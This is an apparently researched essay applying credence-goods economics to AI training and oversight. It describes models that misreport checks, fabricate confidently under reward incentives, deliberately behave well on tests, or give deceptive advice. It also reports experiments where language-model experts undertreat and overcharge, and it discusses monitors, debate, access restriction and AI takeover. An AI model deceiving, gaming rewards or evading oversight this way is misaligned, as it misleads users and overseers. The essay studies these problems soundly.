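A second expert who hopes to win the job has the same motive to exaggerate as the first. Darby and Karni had already discussed removing that motive by having one party diagnose and another treat. A doctor who earns the same fee whatever the prescription, and has no share in the pharmacy, gains nothing by prescribing too much. But the two have to be independent in practice, because a commission from the pharmacy would restore the doctor's motive. Many financial advisers have a similar motive because the firms whose products they recommend provide part of their income.

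Whether it is worth separating diagnosis from treatment depends on how much cheaper it is to do them together. Having one person prescribe a drug and another sell it costs little. But Darby and Karni pointed out that it is easier to repair damage while the transmission or the patient's abdomen is already open. A separate diagnostician would have to open it and close it again, and someone else would then have to reopen it for the repair.

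In the garage example, an expert who sold everybody the expensive repair would waste 4 on each car with a minor problem, or 2 per customer on average. Separation is then worthwhile if the duplicated work costs less than 2 per customer. If the expert would overtreat only one in four of the cars with minor problems, the average waste falls to 0.5 per customer, and the duplicated work must cost less than that.

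A flat fee removes the diagnostician's reason to lie, but it also removes the reason to look carefully. The obvious solution is to pay less when a cheap treatment fails. This is difficult if only the customer can see the failure, because a customer who pays less after a failure has a reason to invent one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain how a 2018 model by Bester and Dahm gets round this by using two experts. Suppose the customer always pays 5 in total for the cheap treatment. If she reports success, the diagnostician gets 2 and the treating expert 3. If she reports failure, they get 1 and 4. She has nothing to gain by lying, and a careless diagnostician still loses money. (The treating expert earns more after a failure, which is harmless only as long as he cannot cause one. In the model, the customer can verify which treatment he provided.)

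### Certificates that few buyers understand

A shopper who wants organic carrots needs no diagnosis, and a second grocer could not tell her whether the first one's carrots were organic. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call such products "label credence goods". Liability also does little for these goods, because no failure ever appears to trigger it. Economists have instead studied third-party quality labels, government minimum standards, and activists who supply information.

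In principle, a truthful certificate should be enough to reveal quality. Grossman and Milgrom argued in 1981 that buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news. The best sellers prove their quality, which makes buyers suspicious of the rest, so the next best have to prove theirs, and so on down. This works only if buyers understand the proof and draw the right conclusion when it is missing.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, analyze a model of a market in which two companies sell AI models. Either company can develop a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to run, and can obtain a truthful certificate for it. Many users don't understand the certificate and choose by price, speed and convenience instead.

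A simplified version with a fixed share of users who understand shows the effect. Greater reliability is worth 6 to each user, but slower answers reduce that benefit by 1 and running the better model costs the company an extra 1 per user, so each user of the better model produces a net gain of 4. Developing it costs 1 per user in the market. Some users find one company more convenient and some the other, by up to 4 units, which lets each company earn 2 per user in the market if neither improves its model.

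| Users who understand the certificate | Profit after developing the better model | Profit without it | Does a company develop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.56 | 2 | Yes |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | No |

The certificate is equally true in both rows, but when only half the users understand it, users will pay only 3 on average for an improvement worth 6, and the company cannot recover its costs. One company's better model would have produced a gain of 1.16 per user in the market, after development costs. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. In this example, the company would escape the trap only if about 78% of users understood the certificate. In the full model, the company can also spend money to help more users understand it, but this may not be enough.

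The trap is probably less severe for large customers. In the model, each company charges everyone the same price, but a real developer could negotiate separately with a hospital or bank that, unlike an individual user, has staff who can read a technical evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues compare certification with minimum standards and liability, neither of which depends on users' understanding. A minimum standard would force both companies to develop the better model, for a net gain of 2 in the example. But it would also apply to people who use AI for brainstorming, where errors do little harm and speed may matter more. Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell. If it added 2 to the cost of serving each user with that model, one company would find the better model worth developing even though only half of users understood the certificate. But liability adds that cost only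 if somebody discovers the error and traces it to the company, so, like reputation, it does little to deter hidden errors.

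## Theory: applying the expert model to AI training and oversight

In the expert model, a garage's honesty depends on how its prices relate to its costs. A language model has no prices or costs of its own, so comparing it to a garage depends on what takes their place.

### Reward as the price

The developer is the buyer during training, with reward as the price, and the user is the buyer after release. The expert model fits training more closely because that is when the reward shapes the AI's behaviour.

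| Expert model | In the garage | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The amount on the bill | Reward |
| Cost | Parts and labour | Any deduction from the reward for length or computing time |
| Undertreatment | Topping up the oil when the engine has failed | Shallow work that looks complete |
| Overtreatment | Replacing a sound engine | Needless length or code |
| Overcharging | Billing for an engine that nobody fitted | Reporting checks that the model never ran |
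| Liability | Payment only if the car runs | Reward only if the output works |
| Verifiability | The old part in the trunk | A log of what the model did |

The markup on a behaviour is the average reward it earns, less any deductions, and training makes behaviour with a high markup more common.

Undertreatment is harder to notice in AI outputs than in car repair, where the driver finds out if the car still doesn't run. If a user asks for a summary of the research on a drug and the model reads only 12 of the 60 relevant studies, a user who has never heard of the other 48 has no reason to complain. Liability helps only if the outcome exposes the omission while the developer can still act on it, as when hidden tests check how a program handles unusual inputs.

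Liability also does less to prevent overtreatment. A garage that receives one price for any working repair chooses the cheapest, because it pays for the parts. Extra work doesn't lower a model's reward unless the developer adds a penalty for it. If a 50-line program and a 900-line program both pass the tests, they earn the same reward. Deducting 0.0001 per line would put the short program ahead by 0.085, but the short program would also come out ahead when the extra 850 lines handle rare cases that the user needs and the tests mostly miss. Some rewards even increase with length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding verbosity and confidence over accuracy pushes models toward detailed fabrication.

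Overcharging is the easiest of the three to prevent, at least for the developer. If a model reports that it ran 40 tests, the developer can check the claim against a log kept by the surrounding software. Like the replaced part, the log proves what happened but not whether those 40 tests were the right ones. Users often see only the final report, so AI services could also bill them falsely.

One difference concerns who sets the prices. The garage posts its own, and customers' suspicion of dishonest lists pushes it toward an honest one. In training, the buyer sets the reward. No market pressure of this kind corrects a badly designed reward, and a developer who cannot judge the outputs may never learn of the flaw. (The original model applies more directly when a language model is itself the seller, as in the experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions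 on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026).)

### What to pay for "I don't know"

Unequal markups help explain why language models state false answers confidently instead of admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests encourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy even when the question is a stranger's birthday and *p* is 1 in 365.

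Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose between models partly by such scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

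A penalty for errors changes the markups. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, the developer sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (For *t* = 0.75 the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
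|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining always earns 0, so the model should answer wherever the entry is positive. Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer would lead to the same choices.

This is a stronger incentive than the garage's equal markups, which left the expert indifferent and relied on goodwill. Here the two options earn the same only at a confidence of exactly *t*, and on either side of it the right choice earns more. But the scheme needs a grader who recognises wrong answers. Suppose the grader accepts a share *m* of them as right. Answering then pays above a confidence of

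(*t* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With a penalty of 3 and a grader who misses half of all errors, the confidence threshold for guessing falls from 75% to 50%. If the grader misses three quarters of them, guessing is always worthwhile again, as if there were no penalty. A developer who knows the miss rate *m* can compensate by raising the penalty (a penalty of 7 restores the 75% threshold when the grader misses half), but for a credence attribute *m* is close to 1 and hard to measure. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the ten tests use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

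The right penalty for errors also depends on the use. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that one model can guess when errors do little harm and abstain when they do serious harm.

Stating the threshold does not ensure that a model acts on it, however. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models and found that their abstention depended on whether the prompt explicitly offered that option, with little effect from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a line telling the model to reply only with an answer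 or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the threshold still made almost no difference to the models' choice when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right. Larger models may do better, as the four models tested by Kalai and colleagues apparently did, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't prove that a model is following the rule.

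Developers can instead reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can also use a separate program to estimate the model's confidence and withhold any answer below the threshold. In Moon's test, this worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon had tuned the estimates on the same questions. When Moon tuned them on different questions, the program did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

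### Where the comparison breaks down

A dishonest mechanic knows he is cheating, but a model can learn to cheat without intending to. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not anything inside the model represents that behaviour as cheating. The mechanic also stops cheating when a customer arrives with an expert, because he can no longer profit from it, while a model can keep a habit it acquired in training even with users who catch it every time. Reputation and legal liability still put pressure on the company that sells the model, but they change the model only if the company retrains or replaces it.

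In the standard model, the expert also diagnoses every problem correctly, whereas many of a language model's errors come from missing information. Kalai and colleagues show that learning to predict text produces errors even when every training document is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Rewarding honesty can then make a model better at expressing uncertainty, but it cannot supply the missing birthdays or expose errors that the model makes confidently.

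Equal rewards are an even weaker safeguard than equal markups. When two behaviours earn the same reward, training leaves their frequencies wherever earlier training or chance put them. A mechanic might forgo a small gain for the sake of a clear conscience, but in training a slight bias in the grader is enough to shift those frequencies. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by *e* raised to its reward advantage. If long answers start at even odds and have an advantage of 0.1, they make up more than 99% of answers after 50 rounds.

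Copies of one model are not competitors either. A rival garage has its own mechanics and gains by exposing a false diagnosis, whereas a second copy of a model has learned the same mistakes and gains nothing by winning the job. Comparing the copies' answers can still reveal errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, so a comparison would have exposed the guessing. But when they asked it how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The correct answer is 1, but two answers of 2 would have seemed to confirm each other.

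Kalai and colleagues tried this kind of second opinion on their four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The buyer of AI work has one advantage over the driver. A developer can give a model the same case a thousand times, or hide a test among real tasks. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 theoretical model by Chen and colleagues in which an AI has imperfect memory and cannot tell tests from real work. In that model, a developer who runs enough tests does as well as if it knew the AI's aims, because a badly motivated AI either eventually reveals its aims or behaves well to avoid detection. The developer must be able to judge the test results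 for this to work.

### The dispute over delegating alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If AI systems do much of this research, as some developers hope, those developers will be like clients who hire an expert in a subject they understand poorly. John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the client's ignorance would be the main bottleneck.

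His illustration is a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. After the expert explains why nobody can draw them, the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. A client who could not do the work does not know what to ask for and cannot tell an expert from a confident amateur, so a developer in that position would reinforce the wrong behaviour in training. The client may also not notice the failure, in which case they cannot learn from it.

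Wentworth thinks that making the AI more capable or less deceptive does little to solve these problems. A better user interface would help, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to prevent. He thinks the best remedy is a more expert client, and that even partial knowledge helps.

Critics reply that people routinely succeed in delegating work they could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. President Kennedy could not have designed a rocket, but he could have offered a prize for a Moon landing, since anybody could see whether the astronauts came back. Wentworth answers that in most successful cases the client either could have done the work or was buying a standard product, and other experts keep the makers of such products in check. His uncle, who has a septic business, hired somebody to write a customer-tracking app, and it turned out slow and buggy.

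The uncle noticed that the app was bad, but he couldn't recognise a good programmer in advance, and he couldn't afford to keep buying finished apps until he found a good one. Quality was an experience attribute for him. The success of the Moon landing was also an experience attribute, but its client could pay for several failures. The replies therefore show that ignorant clients can buy work whose quality becomes clear in use, provided they can survive the bad purchases.

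Liability can greatly help such clients. One critic imagines giving an AI $100,000 and rewarding it only if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion and finds no lawbreaking or other trouble during the following year. The owner needs lawyers and accountants but no business skill. The same contract would not secure good alignment research, because the failure that matters most is an AI seizing control, after which nobody could withhold the reward.

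How much of alignment research a client can judge depends on the kind of research. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked research by how easily people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number, such as a model's score on a fixed test | Check whether the number rose | Search |
| Normal science, such as most biology and physics | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Experience |
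| Conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the far future | Think and argue about it | Credence |

The last column gives an approximate match to the classes of goods and is not part of Carlsmith's ranking. The ranking depends on the available evidence, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science.

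Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith is most worried about the conceptual kind, such as overall safety arguments and descriptions of dangers that nobody can yet test for, because people have a poor record of settling such questions. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to test and improve methods for judging the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that experiments will be enough to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is also somewhat reassured that companies need to solve similar problems to automate biology or engineering, though a failed experiment there usually does less harm and can be repeated.

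One objection is that normal science already depends on conceptual judgement. Two experiments may give repeatable but conflicting figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical, because one of them isn't measuring what its designers think. Carlsmith replies that once somebody suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it. But this reply covers only errors that somebody points out. A researcher can usually check an idea that an AI reviewer says is missing from a paper, but cannot easily confirm a finding that nothing is missing, so that finding is a credence attribute even in an experimental science.

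Evaluators can also judge the producer instead of the product, as readers do when they trust a physics textbook because they trust the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how well it would do on problems they can't. But on problems that people can check, good work and work that looks good to people get the same scores, so success there doesn't show which of the two the AI has learned to produce. The evidence would be even weaker if the AI deliberately behaved well on the checkable problems, and the evaluator would then have to rely on examining the work itself.

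### Relying on an AI of unknown alignment

A client who can't judge an AI's advice can still limit how much depends on it. Fudenberg and Liang model this with a medical treatment known to help 40% of patients. Treating a patient it helps is worth 1, treating one it doesn't help is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody.

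The designer then gives an AI a new fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how this fact relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for a gain of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

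A garage could cheat in the same way by replacing the right number of engines in the wrong cars. An auditor who checked only the total would find nothing unusual.

If these were the only two possible outcomes of using the AI, and the alternative was to treat nobody, the designer should use it only if the best case is more than 60% likely. The designer can also limit what the AI learns. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It cannot get the large group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the known 25%. It can therefore cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. The possible benefit shrinks too, to 0.01 per patient.

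This protection is weaker when about half of patients need treatment. If 50% need it, the AI can report that just over half of the large group do, and so get 99% of patients treated. When a population has several subgroups, a designer who grows more pessimistic should stop using the AI first in subgroups where nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment, and last in those where about half do. Good advice is most valuable in these balanced subgroups because the designer's own information is least useful there.

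The method doesn't require anyone to judge individual recommendations, so it suits credence attributes. It does require reliable figures for each group. It guards against the worst case, an AI that knows the truth and wants to do as much harm as possible. A merely mistaken AI would usually do less damage, so a designer who plans for the worst case gives up some useful advice.

### Informed oversight

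Google DeepMind's approach is to reduce the expert's informational advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a principle of informed oversight, under which the overseer should know everything relevant that the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and should correctly endorse the output in light of that knowledge. If a garage met this standard, the customer would see the mechanic's whole diagnosis and understand it well enough to notice an unnecessary engine replacement.

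People cannot meet the standard unaided once a model is more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues propose forms of scalable oversight. One is debate, in which a human judge lowers one copy's reward when another copy points out a real flaw. This gives each copy an incentive to expose the other's flaws, somewhat like that of a rival garage. Debate also partly answers Wentworth, because the client learns about the work while judging it. But the copies share blind spots, and the judge may be biased even on simple questions. Shah and colleagues also warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and fail to report what it finds.

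They therefore add a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. The developer restricts what the model can access, and monitors pass the most suspicious outputs to more capable and expensive reviewers. A developer who restricts access, like the designer who withholds facts about patients, limits the harm from advice or actions that nobody judged correctly.

Informed oversight cannot reveal information the model lacked. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising. They use "knowing" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. Their example of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. An overseer with only the AI's information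 would have approved the decision. Preventing that failure takes information from outside the model, such as an inspection of the line or a gradual rollout that exposes the problem while the damage is still small.

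## Laboratory markets with human and AI experts

According to the standard model, either liability or verifiability is enough to get every customer the right treatment, although experts still overcharge under liability alone. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 students, who played for money. Their market used the same numbers as the worked example (treatments costing 2 and 6, a solution worth 10, and 1.6 for anyone who does not trade).

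The students played in groups of four experts and four customers and kept their roles for 16 rounds. Liability and verifiability were either in force or not. Experts were either anonymous or identifiable. Customers could remember how an identifiable expert had treated them, but could not see how that expert had treated others. Each customer either met one expert at random or saw all four price lists and chose among them. Combining these four features gave 16 versions of the market.

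After every round, customers learned their own payoff and could work out whether the treatment had succeeded. Without verifiability, they did not learn which treatment the expert had provided.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

The simplest version had anonymous experts and random matching. Without either rule, the model predicts no trade at all.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
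|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Customer's average payoff | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Efficiency is 0% if nobody trades and 100% if everybody trades and gets the right treatment. Undertreatment is measured as a share of customers with a major problem, and overtreatment as a share of customers with a minor problem.

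Liability worked almost as predicted. Under liability alone, more than 80% of the price lists that customers accepted had a price of 8 for the expensive treatment, the same price as in the model.

The market without either rule did better than predicted because some students provided the right treatment at their own expense. Over all 16 rounds, 27% of experts gave every customer the treatment they needed, although providing the cheap one would have saved the expert 4 on each major problem. These experts may still have overcharged, since overcharging was common. But more than a quarter of experts always provided the cheap treatment.

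Customers were still too trusting. They earned 1.00 per round on average but would have earned 1.6 by staying out. They reacted to bad experiences, trading again in 57% of cases after a successful treatment and only 32% after undertreatment. But they learned slowly, because an expert who always provides the cheap treatment still satisfies every customer with a minor problem.

Verifiability failed mainly because of the prices. Experts posted equal markups only about 4% of the time, and about 95% of their price lists made the cheap treatment more profitable. Their most common list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. This looks fair because, if the expert is honest, both sides earn 4 from a minor problem and 2 from a major one. But the expert earns 2 more by undertreating a customer with a major problem.

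Experts were not always honest even when both treatments carried the same markup. At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one. Experts with these prices overtreated 38% of such customers, which wasted 4 units each time and left the customer with the same payoff as the expert. Envy of the customer's higher payoff would explain this. The figure rests on few cases because few experts posted equal markups.

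### Competition, reputation and unnoticed cheating

The efficiency of all 16 versions shows how much more liability mattered than anything else:

| | Random matching, anonymous | Random matching, identifiable | Free choice, anonymous | Free choice, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
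| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

When customers could choose among experts, prices fell by about 2 and more people traded. Without either rule, the extra trade was nearly worthless because anonymous experts undertreated 73% of the customers with major problems. Under liability, competition moved most of the gain to customers, whose average payoff rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Experts earned 1.23, less than if they had stayed out.

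In these competitive markets, verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% with anonymous experts and from 14% to 46% with identifiable ones, which was still less than half of what liability achieved.

Reputation mostly helped experts attract customers. Without either rule and with random matching, making experts identifiable raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment, which costs customers far more, stayed about the same. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even hurt customers by making them too trusting.

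Reputation worked much better in markets for experience goods, which Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran studied in 2007 and 2008. Their market is a special case of the garage game in which every customer has a major problem, so the cheap treatment always fails and the customer always notices. Both reputation and competition had large effects.

The difference may have arisen because cheating often went unnoticed in the credence market, so experts risked less by it. Customers in that market also knew only their own history with an expert, but this is a weaker explanation, because in Huck and his coauthors' experiments it made no difference whether buyers also knew how a seller had treated others.

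### Apprentice mechanics

Students acting as experts might not cheat the way professional mechanics do. *Car Mechanics in the Lab* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014) used the simplest version of the market, with 96 apprentice car mechanics as experts and students as customers. The apprentices were in their third or fourth year of training and already worked in garages.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability |
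|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, mechanics | 11% | 62% | 13% |
| Efficiency, students | 18% | 84% | 16% |
| Overtreatment, mechanics | 20% | 11% | 25% |
| Overtreatment, students | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Liability again helped a great deal, while verifiability hardly helped. But the mechanics overtreated far more often than the students did, even where it lost them money. Without verifiability, an expert earns 4 less by overtreating than by overcharging.

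Beck and colleagues think the mechanics brought this habit from work. In a real garage, a car that wasn't repaired enough comes back, but nobody notices an unnecessary new part. The mechanics overtreated less often as the 16 rounds went on, but still much more often than the students, as one would expect if they were slowly unlearning a habit.

Under liability, 67% of customers traded with the mechanics, compared with 82% with the students. Beck and colleagues suggest that overtreatment discouraged customers from trading with the mechanics. This is doubtful, since customers in that version could not see which treatment they had received and the posted prices were similar. The customers knew that the experts were car mechanics and may have distrusted them from the start.

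### Experts who are unsure of the diagnosis

The experts in these markets diagnosed every problem correctly and at no cost. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) dropped both assumptions in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*. In their market, 576 students played 24 rounds. The treatments cost 20 and 60, a solved problem was worth 150, and 40% of customers had a major problem. The economists set the prices. Customers could see which treatment they got, and an expert whose cheap treatment failed had to pay the customer 50.

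In the version where the diagnosis was always right, experts followed it 77% of the time and 95% of customers traded. In the version where it was right 70% of the time, experts followed it 70% of the time and 90% of customers traded.

An expert who ignores an unreliable diagnosis is not necessarily committing fraud. In this market, giving everyone the expensive treatment becomes the most efficient policy once diagnostic accuracy falls below 65%, so a cautious expert might do so in good faith when accuracy is 70%.

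In a third version, experts chose how accurate their diagnosis would be, from 50% (chance), which was free, to 100%, which cost them 10. With equal markups and uninsured customers, a selfish expert would not diagnose at all, because giving everybody the expensive treatment earns 40 each time and never leads to a penalty. The students still spent an average of about 3.7 on accuracy under these conditions.

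Experts bought more accuracy than selfish experts would have, but less than would have been best for experts and customers together. The most common choice across all conditions was 80%, and only 14% of choices were for full accuracy. An expert with equal markups who moves from 80% to 100% and follows the diagnosis pays 6.4 more and saves 4 in penalties on average, while the customer gains 9.6. Experts who had shown more concern for others in an earlier test bought more accuracy.

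Insurance weakened experts' incentive to be careful. In the versions with fixed accuracy, they followed the diagnosis 72% of the time when an insurer paid the bill, against 76% without insurance. Insurance also raised the share of experts who bought no diagnostic accuracy from 16% to 21%. But 98% of insured customers traded, compared with fewer than 90% of uninsured ones, so insurance raised efficiency overall.

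None of these experiments let customers take a diagnosis to another expert. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) studied second opinions in a separate laboratory market, and Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019) examined how second opinions and customers' own research affect experts' diagnostic effort.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as expert and customer

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei replaced the students with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Four experts competed for four customers in a single round, and an expert without customers earned nothing. Erlei's instructions gave the experts one of four objectives:

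- no stated objective;
- the highest payoff for themselves;
- fairness between expert and customer;
- the highest total payoff for both.

The customers did not know which objective an expert had. Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of objective and rule.

Without liability, no customer approached any expert, whatever the expert's objective and even under verifiability. With liability, every customer did.

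Customers were right to avoid experts with a selfish objective or no objective, because these cheated whenever the rules allowed it. But customers also avoided honest experts. Under verifiability, the experts told to maximise the total payoff posted equal markups and planned to treat everybody correctly, yet got no customers.

The experts also followed their objectives quite literally. Under liability, those told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money between the two sides without changing the total. Those told to care about fairness billed honestly 98% of the time.

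For comparison, Erlei recruited about 300 human experts and 300 human customers online for the same single-round market. About two thirds of customers approached an expert when experts were not liable, compared with 78% when they were. Only 15% to 20% of the experts chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer in some way.

These participants cheated far less than the students in the 2011 study. They played each version only once, so they had no chance to learn that cheating was profitable. The sample was also unusual because about 60% of those who started failed the comprehension test and could not take part.

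Human customers trusted AI experts less than human ones when neither rule applied. Between 44% and 50% approached an AI expert whose objective was its own payoff, compared with 66% for human experts. Erlei measures efficiency as a share of the highest possible income, so a market without trade would still score about 27%. Efficiency was about 38% with AI experts and 61% with human ones. Under liability, both markets had about 77% of customers approaching the expert and an efficiency of about 84%.

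One version gave the AI experts 300 records of how human customers had chosen among price lists. Under verifiability, these experts posted prices of 4 and 8, an equal markup of 2 on each treatment, and attracted as many customers as human experts did. They gave every customer the cheap treatment, even though they gained nothing by cheating. The standard model's assumption that an indifferent expert is honest was false in this case.

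### Disclosing the expert's objective

Erlei then let human experts hand over their decisions to Claude. In some markets the model always had the selfish objective, and in others the expert could choose one. Customers either saw the objective or did not. Without liability or verifiability, the results were:

| Objective given to the model | Customers who approached an expert | Efficiency | Customer's average income | Expert's average income |
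|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, disclosed | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, disclosed | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Most experts delegated to the model, and more did so when they could choose its objective. They most often chose the selfish objective or maximizing total payoff, and about 20% chose fairness.

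Disclosure helped because customers acted on it. When they could see the AI experts' objectives, the share who picked a selfish AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency rose by about 20 percentage points. Erlei puts the gain from liability at about 35 percentage points.

Disclosing a selfish objective that nobody could change only drove customers away. This hurt the experts but helped the customers, who had been earning less than the 1.6 they could get by staying out of the market.

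The last row shows that experts earned most when the model was selfish and customers did not know it, so they might not disclose its objective voluntarily. In the experiment, customers could rely on the disclosed objective because Erlei reported it truthfully. In a real market, a selfish seller would gain by claiming to care about its customers, so somebody would need to enforce disclosure.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

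The problem persisted with a newer model. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Lukas Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the same four objectives, first in 600 single-round markets. Liability again brought in every customer. Without either rule, only experts told to maximise the total payoff attracted any customers, which they did by charging average prices of 2 and 6, exactly what the treatments cost them.

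Under verifiability, GPT-5.1's customers looked at the price level and ignored the markups. Experts without a stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. At these prices, the expert earns 2 from the cheap treatment and 1 from the expensive one, so a customer should expect to get the cheap treatment every time. It works half the time, so the offer is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the customer. Every customer accepted, even though staying out was worth 1.6.

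Selfish experts charged prices of 5 and 9, which had equal markups. Honest treatment at these prices would have been worth 3 to the customer, but no customers came. Staying away was the right choice because these experts also planned to cheat. But the customers had not learned to judge offers by their markups, since they would then have refused the first offer too.

Erlei and Meub then ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition. They left out liability because it had already worked in a single round. Each model could see a record of its own earlier choices and payoffs. Competition soon brought prices down, and most customers began to trade, but the fraud continued:

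| Experts | Undertreatment | Income, neither rule, anonymous | Income, neither rule, identifiable | Income, verifiability, anonymous | Income, verifiability, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2011) | 36–73% | 14.3 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 87–100% | 14.6 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | 97–100% | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 0–5% | 22.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
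| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 3–13% | 21.7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.2 |

Income is the total for all eight players in a round, out of a possible 24. The undertreatment column gives the range across the four conditions.

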